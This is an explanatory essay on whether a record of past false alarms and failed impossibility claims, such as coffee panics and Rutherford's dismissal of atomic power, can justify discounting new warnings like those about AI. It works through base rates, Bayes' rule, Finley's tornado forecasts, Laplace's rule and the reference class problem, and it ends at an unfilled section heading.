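# Can past false alarms and failed impossibility claims justify dismissing a new warning?

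## What are the two arguments, and what is the objection to them?

People who want to discount a warning often point to earlier warnings about other things that turned out to be harmless, and conclude that the new warning is probably unfounded too. A similar argument holds that a new claim of impossibility deserves little weight, because experts have called things impossible shortly before somebody did them. Both arguments depend on an unstated assumption about frequency, either that warnings of this kind are usually false or that impossibility claims of this kind usually fail. Such a frequency is called a base rate, which is the share of cases in a group that have some property.

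Daniel Jeffries made a well-known version of the first argument in a social media thread about coffee. He recounted how monarchs had shut coffee houses as breeding grounds for revolution, and how rulers in parts of the Islamic world had attacked the drink as an intoxicant. He predicted that artificial intelligence would go the same way, and that within a decade children would use it and wonder what the fuss had been about. Zvi Mowshowitz reprinted the thread in *AI #45*, an issue of his newsletter, and put its views at more than 800,000. Other writers list several past alarms. In *Fears of Generative AI Reminiscent of Past Moral Panics*, Magid (2024) cites Socrates' complaint about writing, the scribes who petitioned Genoa against the printing press in 1474, and the Y2K computer bug, while granting that AI has risks people need to manage.

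The usual example for the second argument is Ernest Rutherford, who dismissed the hope of getting power from atoms a day before Leo Szilard conceived the nuclear chain reaction. The computer scientist Stuart Russell used the story in *Of myths and moonshine* (2014) to argue against people who were too confident that AI could never greatly surpass human intelligence.

### Alexander's essay

Scott Alexander criticized the coffee argument in *Desperately Trying To Fathom The Coffeepocalypse Argument* (2024), an essay on his blog Astral Codex Ten that was also released on the Astral Codex Ten Podcast. He had met the argument many times, usually with overpopulation or global cooling in place of coffee. His usual reply was to point out that people have also worried about bad things that did happen, and to ask how anyone can know which kind of case the current one is.

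Alexander first looked for a general principle that might support the argument. "Most technologies turn out fine" does not cover overpopulation or global cooling, which are not technologies. "Doomsday prophecies never come true" also fails, because those two scares concerned mass death, not the end of the world, and mass death has happened more than once. Neither principle explains why anyone would bring up coffee. Without a principle, Alexander argued, the reasoning is no better than concluding that AI is a kind of fish because somebody once wrongly denied that halibut are fish.

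The parody is a little unfair to Jeffries. Alexander paraphrases him as inferring that AI will be safe, but much of the thread predicts that people will accept AI and forget they ever feared it. That prediction may well be right, but it has little to do with safety, since people also accepted cigarettes, which are harmful.

Alexander then noticed the same fault on his own side. He worries about AI, and he had liked the Rutherford story when he first came across it. In *Book Review* (2020), a review of a book by Russell on his earlier blog, Slate Star Codex, he had half-jokingly cited Arthur C. Clarke's First Law as a reason to listen. The law holds that a distinguished but elderly scientist is almost certainly right to call something possible and very probably wrong to call it impossible. Both halves are claims about base rates. But one mistaken physicist cannot show that superintelligence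 is possible, just as one mistaken coffee scare cannot show that AI is safe. Alexander tried three answers to the question of what people are doing when they tell such stories.

The first argument is that the story works as an existence proof, which shows that something can happen by giving one example of it. The coffee story reminds worried people that worry can be mistaken, and the Rutherford story reminds confident people that confidence can be too. Russell used the Rutherford story about as modestly. He said that it proved nothing about AI bringing disaster, and that concern required only a convincing argument for a more than infinitesimal possibility. Alexander objects that one case need not produce even humility. Someone sure of losing the lottery has no reason to doubt it after hearing that somebody else won. Besides, an existence proof refutes only complete certainty, which few people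 in these disputes claim. The lottery example depends on people knowing roughly how many tickets lose. Someone with no idea how often alarms prove false could reasonably learn a little from their first false alarm, but hardly any adult is in that position.

On a second reading, the single story stands for the many similar cases it brings to mind. A listener who hears about coffee remembers the scares over marijuana and violent video games, and one who hears about Rutherford remembers the people who said that no heavier-than-air machine would fly. Alexander answers with counterexamples to both. People worried too little about tobacco, lead in petrol, OxyContin, al-Qaeda, and the tensions in Europe before 1914, and those who called perpetual motion impossible were right.

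Alexander therefore argues that anyone who invokes past panics needs to establish that "moral panics are more common than ostrich-head-burying". (Sociologists use "moral panic" to mean public alarm out of proportion to the threat that provokes it.) Anyone who invokes past failed impossibility claims needs to establish that "failed impossibility proofs are more common than accurate ones". Alexander uses "proofs" loosely. A proof of impossibility is a mathematical demonstration under stated assumptions, whereas Rutherford was only making a judgement. Alexander is asking for a count of impossibility claims of every kind, whatever their basis.

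Alexander doubts that anyone can supply either count. He places the task somewhere between "nobody has done it" and "impossible in principle", and thinks that insisting on it would eliminate more than 90 percent of discourse. That remark could be a complaint about discourse or a reason to think the demand too strict, since people rely on uncounted memories for most decisions. Alexander does not say which. He does reject one attempt to avoid the counting, which is to argue that people have a known bias towards excessive worry and should correct for it. An opponent can just as easily cite a bias towards ignoring whatever is frightening to think about or expensive to fix, so deciding which bias to correct for raises the original problem again.

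His third reading treats the coffee story as one item in a cumulative case. Someone who argues that Russia will win its war with Ukraine may write an article about Russian tanks without thinking that tanks alone prove the claim. How much such an item should change a reader's estimate depends on how the writer chose it. Suppose two armies are compared on 100 features and the eventual winner leads on 60 of them. A feature picked at random has a 60 percent chance of favouring Russia if Russia is going to win, and a 40 percent chance if it is going to lose. A reader who began at even odds and learns that this feature favours Russia should therefore raise the probability of a Russian victory to 60 percent. An advocate who searches all 100 features for one that favours Russia will find it in either case, so the advocate's report should hardly change the reader's estimate.

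People usually hear the coffee story from someone who went looking for it. Alexander allows that the same story, taken from an unbiased survey of past worries, would resemble one random draw, but he thinks one draw would still count for little because people have so much more direct evidence about whether a given thing is dangerous. This step is less secure than the rest of his argument, because people have centuries of direct evidence about coffee, while evidence about something new may be thin or hotly disputed. In those cases, a fairly compiled record of similar cases matters more.

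### Sorting warnings by outcome

Alexander's contrast between panics and ignored dangers is too coarse for counting past cases. To classify a case, we need to know whether anyone gave a warning, whether the danger was real, and whether anyone acted in time. The table applies these three questions to an imaginary dam.

| Did anyone warn? | Was the danger real? | Did anyone act in time? | Name | The dam |
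|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No, or far smaller than claimed | Either | False alarm | An engineer reports a dangerous crack; the dam is sound |
| Yes | Yes | No | Ignored warning | The engineer is right, nobody repairs the dam, and it bursts |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Heeded warning | The engineer is right, a crew repairs the dam, and it holds |
| No | Yes | Usually no | Unwarned danger | Nobody notices the crack, and the dam bursts |

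Ignored and heeded warnings are both true warnings, because the danger was real in each case. The fourth row contains no warning at all.

Alexander uses "burying one's head in the sand" to cover both ignored warnings and some dangers that nobody warned about, and his list of neglected threats doesn't say which are which. The difference matters to someone who has just heard a warning, because unwarned dangers may show that a society worries too little, but they have no bearing on how often its warnings prove true. A commenter on the Astral Codex Ten essay raised a version of this point. Alexander had listed the Black Death, the Second World War and AIDS as prophecies of mass death that came true, and the commenter knew someone who would reply that nobody had predicted any of them far enough ahead. Alexander's comparison also omits heeded warnings, even though an engineer whose warning got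 a dam repaired was just as right as one whose warning was ignored before the dam burst.

Even the coffee panic is hard to classify. Alexander concedes in a footnote that kings had good reason to fear coffee houses, since organising in them contributed to the Glorious Revolution and the French Revolution. A commentator who posts as Davidad, quoted in *AI #45*, makes the same case for Charles II, who tried to ban coffee houses in England in 1675. The king thought that the talk in them could help his enemies, and in 1688 the Dutch used that talk to win over English lords before invading. For the king, this was a true warning on which he failed to act effectively. Fears about the drink itself are a separate matter, and Mowshowitz believes that most coffee drinkers would be better off without it. Because the panic included several warnings that need separate verdicts, counting it as a single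 false alarm is contestable.

### Better versions of the argument

Some defenders offer more than an anecdote. One reader at Astral Codex Ten proposed the rule that most threats do not come about when the people talking them up stand to gain from being believed. Others took the target to be expert prediction in general, but another reader objected that the villains of the coffee story are kings, queens and sellers of alcohol rather than experts. In their video reply, *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Safety Arguments*, Malcolm and Simone Collins tried to work out what separates accurate predictions of doom from inaccurate ones. Each of these proposals improves the argument by narrowing the group of cases, but each still needs a count of the right and wrong predictions within that group.

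A more interesting defence came up in an exchange about a quotation, falsely credited to Plato, that complains about the young. The quotation proves nothing if it shows only that one old man was once mistaken. But if old people made the same complaint in every generation, whatever the young were like, the complaint would carry no information, and a listener could disregard it without knowing whether today's young are worse. Applied to warnings, the argument is that some alarms recur for reasons unrelated to danger.

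The "tech panic cycle" is a published argument of roughly this kind. It began with a report from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF, 2015), a Washington think tank. ITIF modelled a "privacy panic cycle" on the "hype cycle" of the research firm Gartner and held that dire warnings about privacy "routinely fail to materialize". In May 2023 the affiliated Center for Data Innovation extended the idea to AI systems that generate text, images and music, in *Tech Panics, Generative AI, and the Need for Regulatory Caution*. In that paper, Grady and Castro describe four stages of fear about a new technology. In "Trusting Beginnings" few people know the tool and fear is low. In "Rising Panic" activists, threatened industries, politicians and journalists amplify one another until only the most outrageous claims get attention. In "Deflating Fears" the public uses the tool and finds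 it worthwhile, and by "Moving On" people treat the old fears as a joke.

Grady and Castro draw their evidence from the history of printed books, recorded sound and film. American newspapers blamed cheap novels for suicides and for boys running away from home. In the 1920s, headlines blamed jazz for murder, and a Heidelberg physician blamed the jazz age for tooth decay. Grady and Castro attribute these repeated alarms to elites who resent wider access, established industries, professional critics of technology and the press. They warn against arguing that "this time is different", and they advise lawmakers to hold off on rules aimed directly at generative AI until the cycle has reached its last stage. They also concede that many people in the past had legitimate concerns, and that a fear that never came true may have been about a real risk that society and markets adapted to reduce. People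 who repeat the argument tend to leave out these concessions.

This is a much stronger argument than the coffee thread, because it gives a reason why alarm might arise without danger. But it has the kind of gap Alexander would expect. All three histories are of technologies already classed as objects of panic, so they can't show whether alarm over things that proved harmful followed a different course. Matthew Yglesias, also quoted in *AI #45*, observed that a similar thread could equally have mocked people who worried about crack in the 1980s or about the mass marketing of oxycodone. The advice to wait has a related weakness. The last stage arrives when the public has stopped being afraid, but public calm doesn't show that a technology is safe, since the public was calm about leaded petrol while it was poisoning children.

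By September 2026 ITIF was basing its case on the current evidence about AI. It accepted that AI poses real risks that warrant serious investment, but said that claims of an imminent existential threat lack a clear empirical basis. Because this argument is about the evidence for the danger itself, it could be correct even if every earlier panic had been justified.

Alexander's essay leaves open several questions that determine whether past cases can add anything to such direct evidence. What must a base rate measure to be relevant to a new warning, and who decides which past cases to count? How often have public alarms proved right, how often did people ignore real dangers, and how should a warning be classified if people acted on it and no disaster followed? Claims of impossibility need to be counted separately, with mathematical proofs kept apart from expert judgements. If most alarms do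 turn out to be false, how rare would true warnings have to be before a person could safely ignore the next one?

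## What would a base rate have to show?

Past alarms like the one over coffee might give us reason to doubt a new warning if few warnings of any kind come true, or if warnings that look like panics come true less often than other warnings do. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, covers both possibilities.

### Bayes' rule applied to a warning

Let p be the share of warnings that are true, a the chance that a true warning resembles a panic, and b the chance that a false alarm does. "Resembles a panic" has to refer to something people could see at the time, such as lurid headlines or politicians competing to sound alarmed. It can't mean "is a moral panic", because that term implies the alarm is out of proportion, which nobody can know before assessing the threat.

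A fraction pa of all warnings are both true and panic-like, and a fraction (1 − p)b are both false and panic-like. The chance that a panic-like warning is true is therefore:

pa / (pa + (1 − p)b)

Suppose 30 percent of warnings are true (p = 0.3) and 90 percent of false alarms resemble panics. The probability that a warning resembling a panic is true then depends on what share of true warnings also resemble panics.

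| Chance that a true warning resembles a panic (a) | Chance that a false alarm does (b) | Panic-like true warnings per 100 warnings | Panic-like false alarms per 100 warnings | Chance that a panic-like warning is true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 27 | 63 | 30% |
| 0.6 | 0.9 | 18 | 63 | about 22% |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 3 | 63 | about 4.5% |

If true warnings resemble panics as often as false alarms do, the resemblance is worthless as evidence, even though nine in ten false alarms have it. If 60 percent of true warnings resemble panics, the resemblance lowers the chance that a new warning is true from 30 to 22 percent. It is a strong reason for doubt only if true warnings hardly ever resemble panics.

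A feature changes the odds that a warning is true by a factor of a divided by b, known as the likelihood ratio, which measures how much more often the feature appears among true warnings than among false alarms. In the table it is 1, then two-thirds, then one-ninth. Multiplying the starting odds by this ratio gives the new odds. In the one-ninth case, counting per hundred warnings, 30 to 70 becomes 3 to 63. The absolute size of the two rates makes no difference if their ratio stays the same. Arbital's *High-speed intro to Bayes's rule* illustrates this with streams of red and blue water, where halving the proportion of each that gets through leaves the mixture at the bottom the same.

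A list of past panics, however long, is evidence only about b. Anyone who wants to argue from a new warning's resemblance to those panics also has to find out how true warnings looked when they were new. There is some reason to expect that many of them looked like panics too, since a true warning of something frightening would presumably attract the same people who amplify one another in Grady and Castro's panic cycle.

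On the figures above, panic-like warnings are true only 4.5 percent of the time, while warnings that do not resemble panics are true about 79 percent of the time. Anyone who uses the formula to count the resemblance heavily against one warning also has to count a lack of resemblance heavily in favour of another, which they may not want to do.

Psychologists who study argument have reached a similar view of informal reasoning. In *Argument Quality in Real World Argumentation*, Hahn (2020) argues that an argument's strength depends on how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Her example is the argument that a drug is safe because nobody has found side effects. If nobody has run a trial, the argument is worthless, because the absence of findings is equally likely for a safe drug and a dangerous one. The same argument gets stronger as careful trials accumulate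 without finding side effects. By this standard, we can't judge the argument "it looks like a panic" without knowing how often false warnings look like panics and how often true ones do.

Some evidence suggests that people can use such rates when they have them. In *Because Hitler did it!*, Harris, Hsu and Madsen (2012) studied an argument similar to the panic argument, in which people condemn a thing by associating it with Hitler. In one of their three experiments, they gave participants explicit frequencies, and participants' ratings of how convincing the argument was matched the values that Bayes' rule prescribed. So the problem with the coffee argument may be more that nobody has given people any frequencies than that people reason badly from them.

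### Alexander's comparison in two invented worlds

Alexander asked instead whether panics are more common than neglect. He thought that if someone showed they were, we could presume that a new alarm was probably a panic too. Two hypothetical worlds are enough to show that this doesn't follow.

In the complacent world, people have issued 100 warnings, of which 30 were true and 70 were false alarms. Another 200 dangers struck without warning. Neglect is much more common than panic here, so the coffee argument fails Alexander's test. Yet a new warning has only a 30 percent chance of being true, so someone who says it is probably false is right.

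In the vigilant world, people have also issued 100 warnings, but 60 were true. Everybody heeded those 60 in time, and no danger ever came without a warning. There were therefore 40 false alarms and no neglected dangers, so the coffee argument passes the test, even though a new warning is more likely to be true than false.

Alexander's comparison is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for concluding that a new warning is probably false. The listener needs to know the share of warnings that are true. This criticism, including the two worlds, is this reference's own analysis, not Alexander's or his critics'.

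The comparison is flawed because it excludes warnings that people heeded and includes dangers that nobody warned about. The test would give the right answer if we removed the unwarned dangers and if nobody ever heeded a warning, because every true warning would then be an ignored one. Alexander came close to the right group of cases. Just before he states the test in his Astral Codex Ten essay, he mentions moral panics that proved true, but he leaves them out of the test.

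In the 1880s, Sergeant John Finley forecast twice a day whether tornadoes would form in 18 regions east of the Rocky Mountains. *Use of the "Odds Ratio" for Diagnosing Forecast Skill* (Stephenson, 2000) uses Finley's results to compare ways of scoring forecasts. Finley predicted a tornado 100 times and was right 28 times. Another 23 tornadoes formed where he had predicted none, so his 72 false alarms outnumbered unwarned tornadoes by about three to one.

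Stephenson points out that Finley could have made false alarms and missed tornadoes equally common by tossing a coin each time he meant to predict a tornado, and keeping the prediction only if the coin came up heads. That would have left roughly 14 correct warnings, 37 false alarms and 37 unwarned tornadoes. But the coin tosses would have removed correct and false warnings at the same rate, so the share of warnings that were correct would have stayed at a little over a quarter.

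| Case | Warnings | True warnings | False alarms | Unwarned dangers | Share of warnings that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complacent world | 100 | 30 | 70 | 200 | 30% |
| Vigilant world | 100 | 60 | 40 | 0 | 60% |
| Finley's forecasts | 100 | 28 | 72 | 23 | 28% |
| Finley's forecasts after the coin tosses | 51 | 14 | 37 | 37 | 27% |

Meteorologists have separate names for the two quantities. "Frequency bias" is the number of warnings divided by the number of events, and it exceeds one exactly when false alarms outnumber unwarned events. According to *Verification Statistics for Binary Categorical Forecasts*, the Developmental Testbed Center's guide for people who evaluate weather models, frequency bias measures whether forecasters predict an event too often or too seldom, but gives no specific information about how individual forecasts performed. The "false alarm ratio" is the share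 of warnings that were wrong. Alexander's test is close to a test of frequency bias, which would interest somebody deciding whether a society should worry more or less in general, but a person who has already received a warning needs the false alarm ratio.

Finley's record also shows how much can be wrong with the inference from "most warnings are false" to "warnings are worthless". Tornadoes formed on just under 2 percent of the occasions he forecast, so a warning from him raised the chance about fifteenfold, to 28 percent. Had he scattered his 100 warnings at random, Stephenson calculates, about two would have been right. Random warnings are the equivalent of the perennial complaint about the young. To show that an alarm is of this kind, a sceptic has to show that people raise it equally often with and without a danger, which is a much stronger claim than that it is usually false. (Some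 of Finley's false alarms may not even have been false. Stephenson thinks that he seemed to predict too many tornadoes mainly because there were too few observers to report them all.)

A good record of dismissing warnings also doesn't prove much. Finley boasted that 96.6 percent of his forecasts were correct, counting the many times he rightly predicted no tornado. Gilbert, a critic, replied the same year that predicting "no tornado" every time would have scored 98.2 percent. When dangers are rare, someone who predicts no danger every time will nearly always be right, however good the warnings are.

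Alexander's comparison is the right one for impossibility claims. He asks whether failed claims outnumber accurate ones, and those two groups together make up all the settled claims. If 70 of 100 comparable claims failed, a new one has a 70 percent chance of failing, unless something sets it apart from the rest. His comparison has no equivalent of the dangers that came without a warning, because he does not count impossible things that nobody called impossible.

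### Why a chosen example moves a belief so little

Few people who tell the coffee story have counted past warnings, so they are relying on a single case. Alexander's point about the tanks applies here too. A fact drawn at random should change a reader's view a little, but one that an advocate went looking for should hardly change it at all.

Suppose a listener thinks it equally likely that 30 percent or 70 percent of past warnings were true, and so gives a new warning a 50 percent chance of being true. One past warning is then picked at random, and it was a false alarm. The chance of picking a false alarm was 70 percent if 30 percent of warnings were true, and 30 percent if 70 percent were true. The listener should now think it 70 percent likely that the true share is 30 percent, which lowers the new warning's chance of being true to 42 percent. If somebody had instead searched the historical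 record until they found a false alarm, they would have found one under either share, so the chance would stay at 50 percent.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and AI, describes a biased coin in *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, an essay on the website Read the Sequences. The coin is equally likely to favour heads two-to-one or tails two-to-one. A speaker tosses it ten times and truthfully reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth tosses were heads. Yudkowsky says the probability that the coin favours heads could be almost anything, because it depends on how the speaker chose what to report. The probability can be calculated for particular reporting rules. If the speaker picked those three tosses in advance, it is 89 percent. If the speaker reports some three heads whenever there are at least three, it is about 59 percent. If the speaker reports every head, the other seven tosses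 must have been tails, and the probability is 6 percent.

A true and favourable report can count against the speaker's case. A participant in an online discussion reproduced in Gwern's *Biased information as anti-information* (2012) worked out an example. Arguments for a claim vary in quality, and are slightly better on average if the claim is true. An advocate offers his best four, all of them better than the average argument for a true claim. If he had only six to choose from, the four support the claim, with a ratio of 1.29 in its favour. If he had ten, the same four count against it, with a ratio of 0.40, because an advocate with ten arguments for a true claim would probably have found better ones.

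Econlib's *The Bayesian Prisoners Dilemma* suggests asking whether the evidence in an article is stronger or weaker than you would have expected. The coffee example does not do very well by that test, because Jeffries could have chosen a groundless alarm from any period of history and picked one in which the kings' fears had some basis. The example therefore adds no support to the claim that groundless alarms are common. It also gives little reason to think they are rare, since Jeffries was writing a social media thread and may not have searched for long.

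Yudkowsky also warns against the opposite mistake of calling every unwelcome argument filtered and ignoring it. That is hard to excuse in a familiar dispute, where the listener has probably heard the best points on both sides. He thinks two opposed advocates can be almost as useful as one honest inquirer, because each will bring out what the other hides. This works less well for base rates. One side can name false alarms, such as marijuana and video games, and the other can name warnings that proved right, such as tobacco and leaded petrol. Both can stop after half a dozen cases without showing what proportion of warnings were false. To learn that from them, we would need both to continue until they ran out of cases.

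### What a small sample can show

A fair draw of past cases does not have to be large. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace gave a rule for such situations in *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (English translation, 1902). He supposed that the probability of an event is unknown and might have any value from zero to one, weighted each value by how well it predicted what had happened so far, and averaged the forecasts that the weighted values gave. If a sample of n warnings contains s true ones, the general form of the rule puts the chance that the next is true at:

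(s + 1) / (n + 2)

Stephenson describes this as adding one hit and one miss to the record. This addition keeps the estimate away from the extremes when there are few cases. With no cases, the estimate is one half. One randomly drawn false alarm lowers it to one third, a bigger fall than in the hat example because Laplace's observer starts out knowing less. Three true warnings in a sample of ten give 4/12, or 33 percent.

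An unbroken run of false alarms never brings the estimated chance that the next warning is true to zero. That chance is still one in six after four false alarms in a row, and one in twelve after ten. The Developmental Testbed Center's *METplus Practical Session Guide (Version 5.0)* similarly notes that a forecaster who was right about rain four times out of four can truthfully claim 100 percent accuracy, but that the claim has little scientific value.

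Small samples do leave a lot of uncertainty about the share of warnings that are true. On Laplace's assumptions, three true warnings out of ten give a 90 percent chance that the real share is between 14 and 56 percent. Thirty out of a hundred narrow that range to roughly 23 to 38 percent. Ten cases may thus be enough to reject the view that nearly all warnings are false, which the coffee story cannot do, but they cannot establish whether the share is a fifth or a half.

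Complete ignorance is a convenient starting assumption, but someone with good reason to think true warnings are rare should start with a lower estimate. An observer who starts as if she had already seen one true warning and nine false alarms would raise her estimate from 10 percent to 20 percent after seeing the same sample of ten. If two people start with different estimates, those estimates will get closer as the sample grows, provided they accept the same cases.

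Laplace knew that the rule was for people with nothing better to go on. He assumed 5,000 years of recorded history and calculated odds of 1,826,214 to 1 that the sun would rise the next day, but added that the odds were incomparably greater for anyone who understood what governs the days and seasons. An engineer who has inspected the dam should likewise rely more on the inspection than on the record of past dam warnings. Laplace's second caution matters even more for warnings. He wrote that if we change the coin before every toss, we can learn nothing about the next toss from earlier ones. Similarly, past warnings are informative only to the extent that something about how people come to issue them stays the same.

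### Whether the demand would end most argument

Alexander feared that insisting on base rates would eliminate nearly all discourse. It might if people demanded a complete count, but a rough range, openly stated, is often enough. Alexander had already made much of the case for such a range in Slate Star Codex's *If It's Worth Doing, It's Worth Doing With Made-Up Statistics* (2013), where he defended putting invented figures into calculations of this kind. He thought that using numbers helps people avoid gross errors, in some cases by a factor of a hundred, and makes it harder to change standards to suit one's side. For example, people would find it harder to condemn a war under one party's president and accept the same war under the other's if they had to put a number on the suffering before knowing what the question would be. Similarly, people could estimate what share of health warnings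 prove true before learning which warning is in dispute.

Rough numbers also help when people disagree about which of two opposite biases is at work, a dispute Alexander thought they could not settle by just naming the biases. *Caution On Bias Arguments* (2019), also on Slate Star Codex, makes an exception for a bias that somebody can quantify. If someone says that social scientists lean left, an opponent can reply by naming some pressure in the other direction. A finding that 90 percent of them are registered Democrats would give the opponent something to answer. The claim that people worry too much is not yet quantified, but a figure for how often their worries prove unfounded would quantify it.

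The numbers need not all come from data. Alan Turing observed, in a wartime paper on codebreaking quoted on Andrew Gelman's blog (2015), that evidence usually divides into a part for which there are statistics and a less definite part for which one can only use judgement. A person can give a figure for each part and say which rests on statistics and which on judgement.

Suppose a sceptic guesses that between 10 and 40 percent of comparable warnings are true, and that true warnings resemble panics at least half as often as false alarms do, but no more often. Bayes' rule then puts the chance that a panic-like warning is true between about 5 and 40 percent. That wide range supports calling the warning probably false, but not almost certainly false. Whether anyone may safely ignore a 5 percent chance, let alone a 40 percent one, depends on the consequences of acting and of waiting. These explicit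 guesses let an opponent dispute a specific point, either the 40 percent figure or the assumption that true warnings look less like panics than false alarms do.

An honest estimate of the base rate will sometimes range from 10 to 90 percent. Past cases then cannot settle the matter, and whoever made the estimate should look at the direct evidence. Such wide ranges may come more from the choice of cases than from the arithmetic. Someone who counts every scare in the newspapers may well find a far lower share of true warnings than someone who counts only formal warnings from scientific bodies, even if both apply Bayes' rule correctly.

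## Which past cases is a new warning comparable to?

Anyone who compares a new warning with past ones has to choose a group of past warnings, called the reference class. Suppose an engineer tells a newspaper that a dam is cracked. Her warning belongs with other warnings from engineers, but also with other newspaper scares. If 60 percent of engineers' warnings have proved true and only 10 percent of newspaper scares have, both figures can be correct, and a reader who knows both still doesn't know how likely her warning is to be true.

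### One case, many classes

The English logician John Venn described this difficulty in *The Logic of Chance*, first published in 1866. He imagined that living in Madeira harms nine in ten of the Englishmen who go there but helps nine in ten of the people with tuberculosis who do. John Smith is an Englishman with tuberculosis. Both rates can be true because few Englishmen have tuberculosis, but the first is a strong reason for Smith to stay at home and the second is a strong reason for him to go.

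We could try to find the rate for consumptive Englishmen. In *The Theory of Probability* (1949), the philosopher Hans Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. This works for an insurer with millions of records, but it is less helpful for warnings, because each added detail removes cases. There may be hundreds of past warnings about technology, but perhaps only a dozen about technologies that teenagers use. The only warning that matches the new one in every respect is the new one itself, and nobody knows its outcome yet. Reichenbach's rule also doesn't settle which class to use when two classes overlap and nobody has statistics for the overlap, as with the engineer in the newspaper.

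Alan Hájek argued in "The reference class problem is your problem too" (2007) that the problem also affects people who treat probabilities as degrees of belief rather than frequencies. They too must decide which facts about a case to take into account, and their answer depends on which facts they choose. Hájek concluded that conditional probabilities are the basic kind. Smith has one chance of thriving given that he is English and another given that he is consumptive. On this view, the question "How likely is this warning to be true?" is incomplete until we specify what to take as given.

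*Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (2025) argues that statistical tools can efficiently reduce the problem of choosing comparable cases when people make many predictions at once, though they can't solve it for an individual case. Someone judging a thousand warnings could check which ways of grouping cases had produced good forecasts, but with only one warning, they have to defend a grouping by argument.

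### What counts as a moral panic?

Sceptics most often compare a new warning to past moral panics. Cohen (1972) made the term famous in *Folk Devils and Moral Panics*, a study of the Mods and Rockers, two British youth groups whose disturbances at seaside resorts alarmed the country in the 1960s. A newspaper editor called the incidents "without parallel in English history". Five years later the groups had almost vanished from public consciousness. In Cohen's general pattern, people come to see some group or condition as a threat to society's values, the media stereotype it, editors, bishops and politicians condemn it, and experts announce diagnoses. The condition then disappears, sinks from view, or gets worse and becomes more visible, so a moral panic in Cohen's original sense can be about something that is getting worse.

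Later definitions of moral panic are stricter. Garland (2008), in *On the concept of moral panic*, summarizes the five criteria in the standard textbook by Erich Goode and Nachman Ben-Yehuda: concern, hostility towards the supposed culprits, broad consensus, disproportion, and volatility (the alarm starts suddenly and can fade as quickly). An observer could check for concern, hostility and consensus during the alarm, but could not judge disproportion without first assessing the danger.

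P. J. Waddington objected in 1986 that sociologists were calling public alarm disproportionate without any standard for measuring disproportion. He complained that a well-known book by Stuart Hall and colleagues treated British alarm over mugging in the early 1970s as a moral panic without giving a criterion for telling a panic from a sober appraisal. He also found that they had confused the rate at which crime was rising with the size of the rise. If robberies go from 100 to 150 in one year and to 210 in the next, the percentage increase falls from 50 to 40, but the number of extra robberies grows from 50 to 60. Waddington thought the official figures, read properly, supported the view that the problem had become much worse.

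Cohen partly accepted this sort of criticism in the introduction to his third edition (2002). He agreed that nobody can quantify moral gravity, but held that some claims are easy to check. If about 200 people a year make bogus asylum claims, it is out of proportion to say that they are flooding the country. He also insisted that calling something a moral panic does not imply that it never happened.

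Defining a panic as an overblown alarm creates a problem for the sceptic, because a list of panics then leaves out every alarm that was in proportion, however many there were. Similarly, a list of air crashes cannot be used to estimate the risk of flying, because it leaves out the flights that landed safely. The 100 percent failure rate of past panics therefore has no bearing on a new warning until someone has shown that the new warning is also overblown, which is what the comparison was supposed to establish.

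A case Garland describes shows how such a list comes to exclude true warnings. Philip Jenkins, who had written several books on moral panics, set out to debunk the fear of child pornography on the internet. He found a great deal of it, much of it worse than most people could imagine, so in 2001 he published a book raising the alarm instead. If he had found little, the episode would have become another example of a panic. Jenkins was right to change his mind, but a count of the panics in books like his earlier ones leaves out the alarms that the writers investigated and found to be justified.

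Whether an alarm is classed as a moral panic also depends on who is judging, and when. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, several specialists, including Jenkins, declined to call the public reaction a moral panic, although they admitted it mostly fitted the model. Garland attributes this mainly to respect for the victims and the bereaved. Within six years, other writers were applying the label freely. Sociologists have also mostly applied the term to alarms they don't share. Cohen concedes that they used it chiefly against conservative causes.

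White youths murdered Stephen Lawrence, a black teenager, in London in 1993, and an official inquiry later found institutional racism in the police. Cohen thinks the outcry fell short of a moral panic because the police were too powerful to serve as the enemy, too few people could identify with the victim, and people did not agree that the fault ran through the whole of society. None of these reasons depends on whether the problem was real. If Cohen is right, looking like a panic may be weaker evidence against a warning than the sceptic needs.

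By 2002 Cohen was at least as interested in denial as in overreaction. People deny that an atrocity happened, admit it but say it was not what it seemed, or say it was justified. He wanted to encourage "something like moral panics" about mass atrocities to break through such denial. Garland thinks "panic" is the wrong word for a deserved reaction. He also notes that the sociology of these reactions has names for overreaction and denial but none for getting it about right, so nobody can use that literature to work out a base rate of overreaction.

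### Orben's cycle of technology panics

Fears about new technology are a narrower class with a better researched history. *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (Orben, 2020) begins with Mary Preston, an American paediatrician who reported in 1941 that more than half of the children she had studied were severely addicted to radio and film crime dramas, and compared many of them to chronic alcoholics. The number of radios Americans owned had grown from 6,000 in 1922 to 44 million by 1940. Few parents would now object to a child listening to a radio play, but Orben, a psychologist, finds that the same questions about addiction and violence came up again over comic books, television, video games and social media.

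Her cycle has four stages. A society starts to worry about a new technology, usually on behalf of children. Politicians take up the worry, which is easy for them and wins them attention, and hand the search for answers to scientists. The scientists have no theory that carries over from the last technology, so they begin again with crude questions about whether the new one harms all children. Before they make much progress, a newer technology arrives, attention moves to it, and the cycle restarts.

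In Grady and Castro's cycle, fear subsides because people come to like the tool, whereas the panics Orben describes end because people get distracted. She writes that evidence did not relieve society's concerns in any of her cases. If she is right, a fear's disappearance is poor evidence that it was groundless, since a well-founded fear would have disappeared too.

Orben thinks some of the fears went beyond the evidence. A US task force named television violence as a major contributor to violent behaviour, although important studies had found that television did not make children more aggressive. But she mainly criticizes slow and repetitive research, and she doesn't count how many fears came true. She wants society to spot harmful technologies quickly and curtail them. She also takes seriously the problem, described by David Collingridge, that a technology may be too entrenched to control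 easily by the time its bad effects are obvious. This problem is a reason to act before the evidence is complete, whereas Grady and Castro advise lawmakers to wait until the fear has passed.

Others have repeated the argument in more sweeping terms. A 2020 ITIF podcast episode, *Technology Panic Attacks, From Radio to Social Media, With Amy Orben*, introduces her work with a reference to "generations of fear mongers". *Avoiding Irrelevance*, a paper on technophobia in psychology, states in its abstract that as people adopt a technology en masse, early concerns about it prove "overinflated and then inaccurate". That is a claim about the base rate of false alarms, and Orben's history can't support it. Her cases also come almost entirely from media that children use in their leisure time, so they provide little evidence about warnings over a drug or a reactor.

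### The outside view and its critics

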